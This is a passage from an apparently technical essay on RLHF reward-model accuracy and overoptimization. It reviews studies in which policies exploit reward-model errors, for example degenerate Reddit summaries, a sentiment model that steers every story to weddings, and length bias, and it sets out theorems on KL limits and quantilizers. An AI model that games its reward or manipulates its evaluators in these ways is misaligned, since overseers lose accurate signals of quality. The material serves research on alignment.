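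Changing a small share of tokens can still matter a lot. Six percent of a 200-token answer is 12 tokens, and one early "cannot" is enough to turn an answer into a refusal. The comparison also covers the combined effect of training on demonstrations and RLHF, so it doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution. But a small combined change limits how much RLHF could have altered these responses token by token.

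Lin and colleagues then gave pretrained models a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three worked examples. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5. The prompted Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF-trained version. With 7 billion parameters, the prompted model averaged 4.33, below the RLHF-trained version's 4.47. The smaller prompted model also scored lower on safety, at 4.29 compared with a perfect 5 for the RLHF-trained version.

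The prompt itself drew on RLHF, however. Lin and colleagues wrote the examples after noticing that ChatGPT often answers in lists, which they attribute to its reward model, and they adapted the general instructions from Llama 2's chat version. They showed that a strong pretrained model can imitate the style of an RLHF-trained assistant from a few examples, once someone has learned what style people like. They did not recommend the method as a full replacement for training, which they said may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

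Later work found more limits. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the same prompt on a wider set of models. On the first turn of a conversation, the prompted models were competitive but fell short of their officially fine-tuned versions in all but two cases, both with models that Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn they were significantly worse, perhaps because the prompt contained no examples of longer conversations. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that style and format stopped improving after about 100 fine-tuning examples, but reasoning kept improving with more examples.

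*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a few demonstrations taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. The rewards were verifiable, so the results don't show what a learned reward model would contribute.

Much of this disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace them with the complexity of a task given a model, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance with access to the model's weights. That length includes any prompt, training data or weight changes in the program. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a long program without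 a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length, so they searched for short programs that worked, whose lengths give an upper limit on the complexity.

Programs of 151 kilobytes or less were enough for models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of the tasks tested, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. Models that had only been pretrained could reach the same performance, but often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training, meaning all the training that follows pretraining, cut the required program length by several orders of magnitude.

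This supports the view that pretraining supplies most of the information in an assistant. The rest can still matter, because a small amount of information can determine which of its many abilities a model uses. In Ziegler and colleagues' accident, flipping the sign of the reward, a single bit, led the model to write pornography instead of cheerful fiction.

### What reward-model accuracy measures

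Measuring a reward model's accuracy is a more direct way to find out what it has learned. Researchers set aside pairs of responses that raters have compared, and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Guessing would be right half the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the rater's choice 72.4% of the time for the groups of raters they were trained on, and 69.6% of the time for a group they were not trained on.

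The raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurate any reward model could have been. Suppose that a share $q$ of raters favours the more popular response in a pair. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and a model that always picks the popular response matches a single rater with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement means that $q$ is about 84%. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match them only 72.6% of the time. The best possible accuracy was therefore between about 73% and 84%, and these reward models fell short of it by anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points.

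Benchmarks avoid some of this noise by using pairs with a clearer answer. *RewardBench* (2024) collected prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new prompts written by people. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and in five of them the reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing is right only 25% of the time.

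Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. The change from pairs to sets of four, rather than harder questions, could account for much of the drop. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the best of four about 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent. Even so, recent reward models still make many mistakes on ordinary-looking responses, before any policy has been optimized against them.

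### When a more accurate reward model teaches less

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful reward model, either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scorers tended to produce worse results when used for RLHF. Malik and colleagues, however, say that scores on their version of the benchmark correlate highly with later performance.

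*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) explains why an accurate reward model can still be of little use for training. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. Training makes a response more probable to the extent that its score exceeds the policy's average for that prompt, so if the policy's responses all score nearly the same, training changes the policy very little. The paper proves that when a reward model's scores for the initial policy's responses vary little, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly.

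Suppose a starting model gives four responses equally often, and two reward models score them as follows:

| True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3 |

Model A orders all six pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, so its accuracy is 83%. The starting model's average quality is 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under model A has an average quality of 1.51, and the optimal policy under model B has 2.44, so the more accurate reward model produces almost no improvement.

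Multiplying model A's scores by 100 would fix this example and raise the average to 2.49. In practice, the same multiplier has to work for every prompt, and the gaps between scores may be tiny on some prompts and large on others. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a variance of 1 across all prompts together, which doesn't guarantee any particular spread within each prompt. Best-of-n sampling would not have this problem, since it uses only the order of the scores, and model A would be the better choice there.

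The spread of scores also depends on the policy. A reward model might easily tell a strong model's responses from a weak model's, and so do well on a benchmark that mixes them, but give nearly the same score to all the responses of the policy it has to train. Razin and colleagues conclude that different reward models work best for different starting models, and that no benchmark based on accuracy alone can identify the best one for training. When optimization is tightly limited, RLHF depends most on whether the reward model separates better from worse among responses the starting model is already fairly likely to give.

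### Accuracy near the starting model and human values

A reward model could do that well without containing an accurate model of human values. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of "human values".

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and concluded that raters' choices did not match the idea of quality the researchers had wanted the policy to learn. Raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news articles and 96% for Reddit posts. But the policy had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Copying kept the summaries truthful, and the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying.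 The researchers also suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick way to judge accuracy.

This reward model succeeded by the usual measure, because raters chose the outputs of the policy trained on it. Held-out pairs labelled by the same raters could not have revealed the problem, since the labels would have contained the same mistake. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it, and their warning applies to most of the preference rates above.

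Nakano and colleagues had a similar worry about their question-answering system. Raters judged its answers by the references they cited, which created an incentive to select sources that raters would find convincing even when those sources did not fairly represent the evidence. A reward model that predicted those raters perfectly would have created the same incentive.

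## How quality changes as optimization increases

The summarization experiment that Simplicia cited used human raters to test how far optimization could go. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, whose authors often add a short summary of their own. The team trained the starting model on those summaries and a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of summaries. They then used PPO to train policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Raters compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written.

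Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model's predictions of raters' preference for the summaries kept rising, but their actual preference fell behind the predictions and then declined. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with raters' preferences.

Three policies trained against this reward model with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, respectively. Halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL by five. The team also published summaries of about 48 tokens from a policy at 250 nats. At 1 nat per token, a policy that always gave the same typical summary of a post would reach only about 48 nats, so a policy at 250 has to write text that the starting model would almost never produce.

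The published summaries are strange. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy described a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and ended with an obscene demand for a change of policy. Its summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a girlfriend follow nearly the same template, with the same misspellings and often the same plea, "pls halp". Yet Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of each post, so even at this distance the policy had kept some of what makes a summary useful.

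The team's final policies, trained against a later reward model, were 14 and 18 nats from their starting models. Raters preferred the summaries of the smaller policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only on those reference summaries, the figure was 43%. The useful range of optimization was therefore not tiny, since 14 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain.

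The team also used best-of-n sampling to optimize ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level. Limiting $n$ could have prevented the decline in both cases, but it could not have made ROUGE as useful as a reward model.

### The wedding-party model

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the writer janus, describes another case at OpenAI, which accidentally overoptimized a language model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model would eventually describe a wedding party, whatever prompt it received. The evidence is an anecdote janus heard from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when this happened.

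The change of subject usually made sense within the story. But in at least one case, the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding party. Christiano said that the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and that as far as he knew OpenAI did not investigate further. The post gives no KL figure and presents the story as "something like this", so it is good evidence that such a model existed but poor evidence of how hard OpenAI had optimized it.

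A weak predictor of sentiment may well be more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then raise the score of almost any story, whereas a reward for following instructions favours different responses to different prompts. The reward model may not have made a mistake, however. Wedding parties are cheerful, and even a perfect measure of cheerfulness would push a policy toward the most cheerful subject it could find, although nobody wanted every story to be as cheerful as possible.

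Most of these stories were apparently coherent, unlike the strange Reddit summaries, and a policy that writes them need not be far from its starting model. If the starting model ended one story in 10,000 at a wedding party, a policy could end every story that way with a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from the starting model.

### Replacing the raters with a reward model

Collecting human ratings for many policies at many levels of optimization is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This gold reward model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They made 100,000 such comparisons, kept back 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

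The team then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. Because they had defined the gold score as the true reward, they could easily track it throughout training. They set the starting model's average reward to zero, so a positive gold reward means an improvement on that model.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. To describe these curves, the researchers used the square root of the KL divergence,

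$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

A simple case shows why the square root is a natural choice. Suppose the starting model's proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies that distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$, which raises the mean score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and gives a KL of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain in proxy reward is therefore $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$, which is proportional to $d$. In the experiments, the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to $d$, although a straight line did not fit well.

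The gold reward followed these formulas closely:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n sampling and the second for reinforcement learning. In each, $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization improves the responses at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gains shrink. (With these subscripts, $\beta$ is a constant fitted to the data and has nothing to do with the KL penalty coefficient.)

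Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. It predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because they chose it after comparing several forms on the data, and researchers can often find a formula that fits data they have already seen. That formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for the very start of training.

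### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}} d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d - \beta_{\text{RL}}$, which gives

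$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*$$

We can illustrate what these formulas imply with the invented coefficients $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 0.8$, $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.16$, $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 0.45$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.15$.

| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
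|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.78 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 25 | about 200 billion | 0 | 1.04 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.11 (peak) |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0 |

With these numbers, a developer who used best-of-n would lose only 7% of the peak reward by drawing 60,000 samples, and would never have enough compute to draw the number of samples needed to do worse than the starting model. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit, because its KL keeps growing as training continues.

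For any positive coefficients, the curves are also quite flat near their peaks. If $x$ is the distance $d$ divided by its value at the peak, the gold reward as a share of its maximum is $2x - x^2$ for best-of-n and $x(1 - \log x)$ for reinforcement learning. A developer who stops at half the peak's KL gets 91% of the maximum with best-of-n and 95% with reinforcement learning. Stopping at twice the peak's KL gives 83% and 92%. A developer therefore doesn't need to find the peak exactly. Because most of the benefit comes well before the peak, mild optimization would be sensible even with a fairly good reward model, and stopping early doesn't show that the reward model is poor.

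RLHF still needs some limit on optimization in this setting. At equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n did, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold reward. After that peak, further increases in proxy reward reduced quality.

### Better reward models and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. For best-of-n, both fitted coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ worked for every size, and only $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell as the reward model grew.

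The peak is very sensitive to that change because $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ appears inside an exponential in its formula. If $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ in the invented example fell by a fifth, from 0.15 to 0.12, the peak would move from 55 to about 245 nats and the maximum gold reward would rise from 1.1 to 1.9. Real changes may be smaller, but a modest improvement in the reward model could allow much stronger optimization.

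More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them improved gold reward only slightly. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. A reward model that always predicts 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Averaged over reward-model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same data, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 comparisons.

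In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues held best-of-n at 1,000 samples, which limits the KL divergence from the starting model to 5.9 nats, and varied only the reward model. Reward models that had learned almost nothing from their comparisons produced little gain, while those trained on more data produced better responses. Closeness to the starting model therefore can't explain the improvement by itself.

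The team also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization about equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data.

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, and the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy more. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both policies, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization. By contrast, Wentworth, writing as Doomimir, had heard that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more.

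This is evidence against a simple version of Doomimir's claim, but it is not strong, because two sizes are too few to establish a trend and both policies are far weaker than current models. The experiment also measured how much the policies exploited the proxy's mistakes about the gold model, while Doomimir was mainly worried about the raters' mistakes.

### What the KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found no measurable difference in the gold reward reached at a given KL from the starting model. This suggests that the penalty itself isn't what makes RLHF work, since it didn't produce a better policy at the same distance. A larger coefficient made training settle at a smaller KL, so its effect on gold reward resembled early stopping.

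The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given KL, possibly because it discourages changes that move the policy away from the starting model without increasing that reward. But it did not raise the gold reward, so by this measure it did not make the responses any better.

The result weakens the claim that RLHF depends on the penalty, because policies trained without one still improved considerably before they declined. In these experiments a developer needed to limit how far the policy was optimized, and a penalty was one of several ways to do that. The sceptic can accept this, since the original argument was that optimization must be kept weak, by whatever method.

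Several things could limit how widely the finding applies. The researchers warn that it may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and PPO's clipping restrained all of their policies to some extent. Gold reward measures the average quality of individual responses, so it would not show the loss of variety that concerned Korbak and colleagues.

### Why the gold reward falls

Errors in the reward model don't obviously explain why responses get worse. If half of the optimization goes into exploiting those errors, the other half should still improve responses somewhat. Gao and colleagues explain the decline using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of failures under Goodhart's law as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

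Regressional failures come from noise. Suppose the proxy score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected quality of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error have the same variance, the fraction is one half. A response with a score of 2 then has an expected quality of 1, and a response with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Selecting for high scores brings less improvement than the scores suggest, but it never makes the responses worse. Noise of this kind can slow the gains and cannot reverse them. (Errors with heavier tails can behave differently.)

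Extremal failures happen when optimization reaches responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are consistently better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favor length even past the point where it adds nothing or makes an answer worse. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized policies give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

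Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias toward longer summaries. They asked people to make small edits to improve summaries, and checked whether their larger reward model preferred the improved versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human evaluators. A bias of that size does limited harm when summaries are similar in length, but a policy that can keep adding words can exploit it much more.

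In a causal failure, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the effect of noise in their data. Adversarial failures, in which the policy manipulates the proxy, would be more serious. The researchers thought their models were too weak for this and warned that the fitted formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

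They therefore attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal failures, which they associate with the $\beta$ term in each formula. They attribute the gap between proxy and gold reward that is present from the start to noise. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it separately. The results show that gold reward falls and that simple noise can't be the whole explanation, but they don't show which responses caused the fall or how those responses differed from the training data.

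Best-of-n can only select responses that the starting model wrote, so a selected response can be unlike the reward model's training data only because it is rare. The best of 60,000 answers to a question may be fluent and still differ from anything in the reward model's 90,000 training comparisons, which covered many prompts. Staying close to the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that responses resemble the reward model's training data, and the reward model's accuracy depends on that resemblance.

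### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train a policy directly on people's comparisons and have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

$\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term $\beta \log Z$ cancels, and the prediction of raters' choices depends only on the policy and the starting model. DPO adjusts the policy until that prediction matches the recorded choices as well as possible, so the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

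In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimization in DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's summary to be better than the one in the dataset.

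All the methods produced the familiar curve, in which the win rate rose with KL and then fell. When $\beta$ allowed a large KL, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form that had fitted best-of-n, did about as well, so their data support a rise and fall but do not favour either formula.

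The result is puzzling if overoptimization means that a policy finds responses that a reward model mistakenly scores highly, because these methods learn from a fixed set of responses and never use a reward model to score the policy's new ones. But the recorded comparisons directly constrain only the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. A policy can fit a comparison by making both responses less likely, provided that the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the comparisons. The researchers found that preferred responses did become less probable during training, and that summaries improved at first but got worse as this went further.

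Larger models overoptimized less. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. In DPO, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, so this result fits the earlier finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization. It need not contradict the earlier finding that policy size made little difference.

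Length was again part of the problem. In smaller models, the reward implied by the model's probabilities followed response length more closely. Correcting for length changed how win rate varied with KL but did not prevent overoptimization, so optimization must have exploited other errors as well.

### Errors the judge cannot see

Each of these curves depends on its judge, whether that is a group of raters, a gold reward model or GPT-4. A worked case published by Gao and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They used best-of-n with a small proxy to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with these results:

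| Number of samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels, with remarks about buying clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy prefers a tornado to the correct answer, and the gold model recognizes this as a mistake. But the gold model also gives the pothole a higher score than the sponge. By the measure that defines truth in this experiment, drawing 30,000 samples gave a better answer than drawing 10, although a person who knew the riddle would disagree. (The researchers caution that results for a single question are much less regular than averages over many.)

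"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" acknowledges that its experiment measures the difference between the proxy and the labels used to train it, but not between those labels and what people actually want. The proxies and the gold model were also all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared some mistakes. If so, optimization against the proxy could favour those mistakes and still raise the gold reward.

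Human raters avoid the second problem but not the first. Ziegler and colleagues had found a mismatch between raters' choices and the researchers' idea of quality. To prevent this, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This makes it less likely that the raters were rewarding something the researchers would have rejected, such as wholesale copying, though both groups could still have made the same mistakes.

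Doomimir's objection to Simplicia's evidence therefore applies to Gao's experiment too, since the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the outcome.

Despite this objection, the measured decline is real. When raters or a gold model find that responses are getting worse, the proxy has errors that the judge can detect. But if errors that the proxy and judge share also grow with optimization, true quality will peak earlier than the measured curve suggests. In the invented best-of-n example, suppose that errors the judge can't see lower true reward by another $0.2d$. True reward is then $d(0.6 - 0.16d)$, which peaks at 0.56 at 3.5 nats, instead of at 6.25 nats. A developer who stopped at the measured peak would see a gold reward of 1.0, but true reward would have fallen to 0.5.

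## What staying close to the starting model guarantees

Measured curves show where quality peaked for particular policies, reward models and judges. But a developer who relies on closeness to the starting model needs a reason to expect that every policy within the limit will be acceptable, including policies nobody has trained yet. Several researchers have tried to prove this kind of guarantee, and how much they could prove depends on how they measured closeness and what they assumed about the reward model's errors.

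### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one of the simplest limits, the quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by a utility function and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, the base distribution weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer picks from the highest-ranked tenth of what a person might do.

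Taylor showed that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times the expected cost of acting on the base distribution. The proof is short. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction by $1/q$ and sets every other probability to zero. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{top } q} \pi_0(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

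According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better by the utility function.

For RLHF, the base distribution would be the starting model and the utility function would be the reward model. The guarantee does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. It holds even if the reward model scores the most harmful responses highest, so it is about as close as theory comes to the claim that weak optimization alone is enough.

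The quantilizer guarantee assumes that the base distribution is safe. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* states this assumption as an unknown cost whose average under the base distribution has a known limit. If the starting model does something disastrous in one response in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ could do it in one in a thousand. At 10 nats from the base distribution, $q$ is about 1 in 22,000, and the guarantee allows the disaster in up to 2.2% of responses.

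The guarantee also covers only a single choice. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The increases in probability multiply, so if a language model quantilized each of 20 successive choices with $q = 0.5$, a particular sequence could become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times more likely. The developer would have to apply the limit to the whole response, or to the whole conversation if the harm builds up over several turns.

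GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but best-of-$n$ sampling is close to a quantilizer. It makes each response at most $n$ times as likely as under the starting model, so its expected harm is at most $n$ times the starting model's.

### What a KL limit guarantees

A KL penalty provides less protection, because it limits the average logarithm of the probability ratio and not the ratio itself. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between any event's probability under the policy and under the starting model to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. RLHF policies often go well beyond 2 nats, and 10 nats can turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into a common one, so no tighter inequality could guarantee that rare behaviours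 stay rare at that distance.

Even a tiny KL divergence from the starting model may not limit how much the average reward can change, because a reward model's scores may have no maximum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error, and studied what happens when the error has a heavy tail.

Suppose that ordinary responses score around 0, but the starting model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a response that the reward model scores at 1,000,000. If a policy gives this response once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves like the starting model, its mean proxy reward rises by 100. The KL divergence is about

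$$0.0001 \times \log(100{,}000) - 0.0001 \approx 0.001 \text{ nats}$$

If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at this KL could raise the mean score by more than about 0.05. A gain of 100 would require a KL of 5,000 nats.

With rarer exploits that score higher, a model can make the same gain while staying even closer to the starting model. In the table, each exploit scores 100 times higher than the one before and is 1,000 times rarer.

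| Exploit's score | Probability under starting model | How often the policy uses it | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 100 | 0.00001 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean. They pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$. Those responses then contribute at least $c$ to the mean, and the KL is roughly

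$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U > t)}$$

where $P$ is the probability under the starting model. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the KL settles at a fixed amount and extra reward always has a price. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, and the KL shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. Since $c$ can be any number, there are policies with as much proxy reward as one likes at almost no KL.

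Almost none of that reward reflects true utility. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility has a light tail, a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model approaches zero cannot improve it, so the gain in reward must come from the reward model's error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, but it means only that true utility ends up no higher than the starting model's. In the example, a user would get the same kind of answer as before in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

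The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never sample the rare responses they depend on. Such policies are also usually not optimal under the penalized objective. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would always give the exploit, because doing so adds a million points of proxy reward and only 20.7 nats of KL. Under a KL cap of 10 nats, the policy with the most proxy reward would give the exploit in about 52% of its responses. Kwa and colleagues expect little or no true gain under a KL cap, because once most of the reward comes from exploits, better answers add almost nothing to it. With a fixed penalty coefficient, they think proxy reward and KL are both more likely to keep growing, possibly along with true utility.

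### When weaker penalties help

Kwa and colleagues also prove that strong optimization can help. If true utility and error are independent and both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ falls toward zero.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why. Since $U = V + X$,

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{U/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$$

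If error and true utility are independent under the starting model, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ favours responses with large errors without affecting true utility, which has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized it directly with the same $\beta$. This requires an error tail thin enough for the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ to be finite. If true utility is normal with a variance of 1, its mean rises by 1 at $\beta = 1$ and by 10 at $\beta = 0.1$, however noisy the reward model is. On these assumptions the sceptic would be wrong, because a developer who limited optimization would only lose quality.

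Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so the assumptions cannot all hold for real reward models. Kwa and colleagues think independence is the one that fails. For example, a bias toward length breaks it, because padding an answer both raises the error and lowers the quality. In the earlier example with three responses, the tails were as light as possible because all the rewards were between −5 and 5, but independence failed because the overrated response was also the worst one.

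It might seem enough for the error to average zero at every level of true utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. True utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right whenever true utility is above 1 or below −1. In between, it adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Now keep only responses with a proxy score above 6. Such a score could come from a response with a true utility above 6, but these are so rare that a mediocre response with a large error is more than a million times as likely. Even with a much higher threshold, the average true utility of the selected responses never gets much above 1. (The paper gives 0 as the limit, but the normal error favours the upper end of the middle range and pulls the average toward 1. It stays bounded in either case.)

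This selection rule, which keeps everything above a threshold, is a quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues analysed it to check that their results were not specific to KL divergence. If errors are independent of true utility and their tail is heavy enough compared with utility's, raising the threshold eventually returns average true utility to the base distribution's level. A quantilizer therefore limits harm but can't guarantee any benefit, and keeping a smaller top fraction can remove gains that a larger one produced.

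### Tests on two reward models

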